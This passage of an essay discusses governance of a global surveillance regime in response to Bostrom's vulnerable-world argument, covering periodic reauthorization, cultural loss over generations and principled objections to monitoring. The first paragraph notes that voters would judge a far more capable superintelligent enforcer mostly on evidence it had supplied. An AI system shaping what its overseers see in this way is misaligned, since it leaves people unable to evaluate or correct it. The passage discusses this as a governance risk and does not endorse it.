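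Requiring people to renew the arrangement regularly might help, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) identifies governance failures that persist in a limited superintelligent authority subject to periodic reauthorization, even under favourable assumptions about alignment. Human institutions depend partly on overseers who can evaluate what officials disclose. People voting on whether to keep the monitoring would have to judge an enforcer far more capable than they are, mostly on evidence it had given them.

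Two hundred years is also long enough to destroy much of the variety that the oversight was supposed to protect. After about eight generations, nobody on the island that rejects surveillance would remember life without it, unless people lived much longer than they do now. The islanders might resume their old customs once the sensors were gone, but they would have to reconstruct them from books. If communities are to return to the way they were before, temporary monitoring probably has to end within the lifetime of the people who agreed to it.

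Others hold that a minimal order can't include monitoring private life, however few its rules or brief the monitoring. An enforcer that sees everything could do anything, they would argue, so any limits on it are only promises. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* is sceptical both of the surveillance Bostrom discusses and of the assumption that government should oversee licensed sites. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects even Bostrom's limited claim that the danger is one reason among others for surveillance.

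People who hold this view can still accept inspections of uranium mines, arsenals and dangerous laboratories, so the view has few drawbacks as long as nobody can make a catastrophic weapon at home. If somebody could, its supporters would have to show that some other protection was good enough, or accept the danger on behalf of billions of people who might not share their principle.
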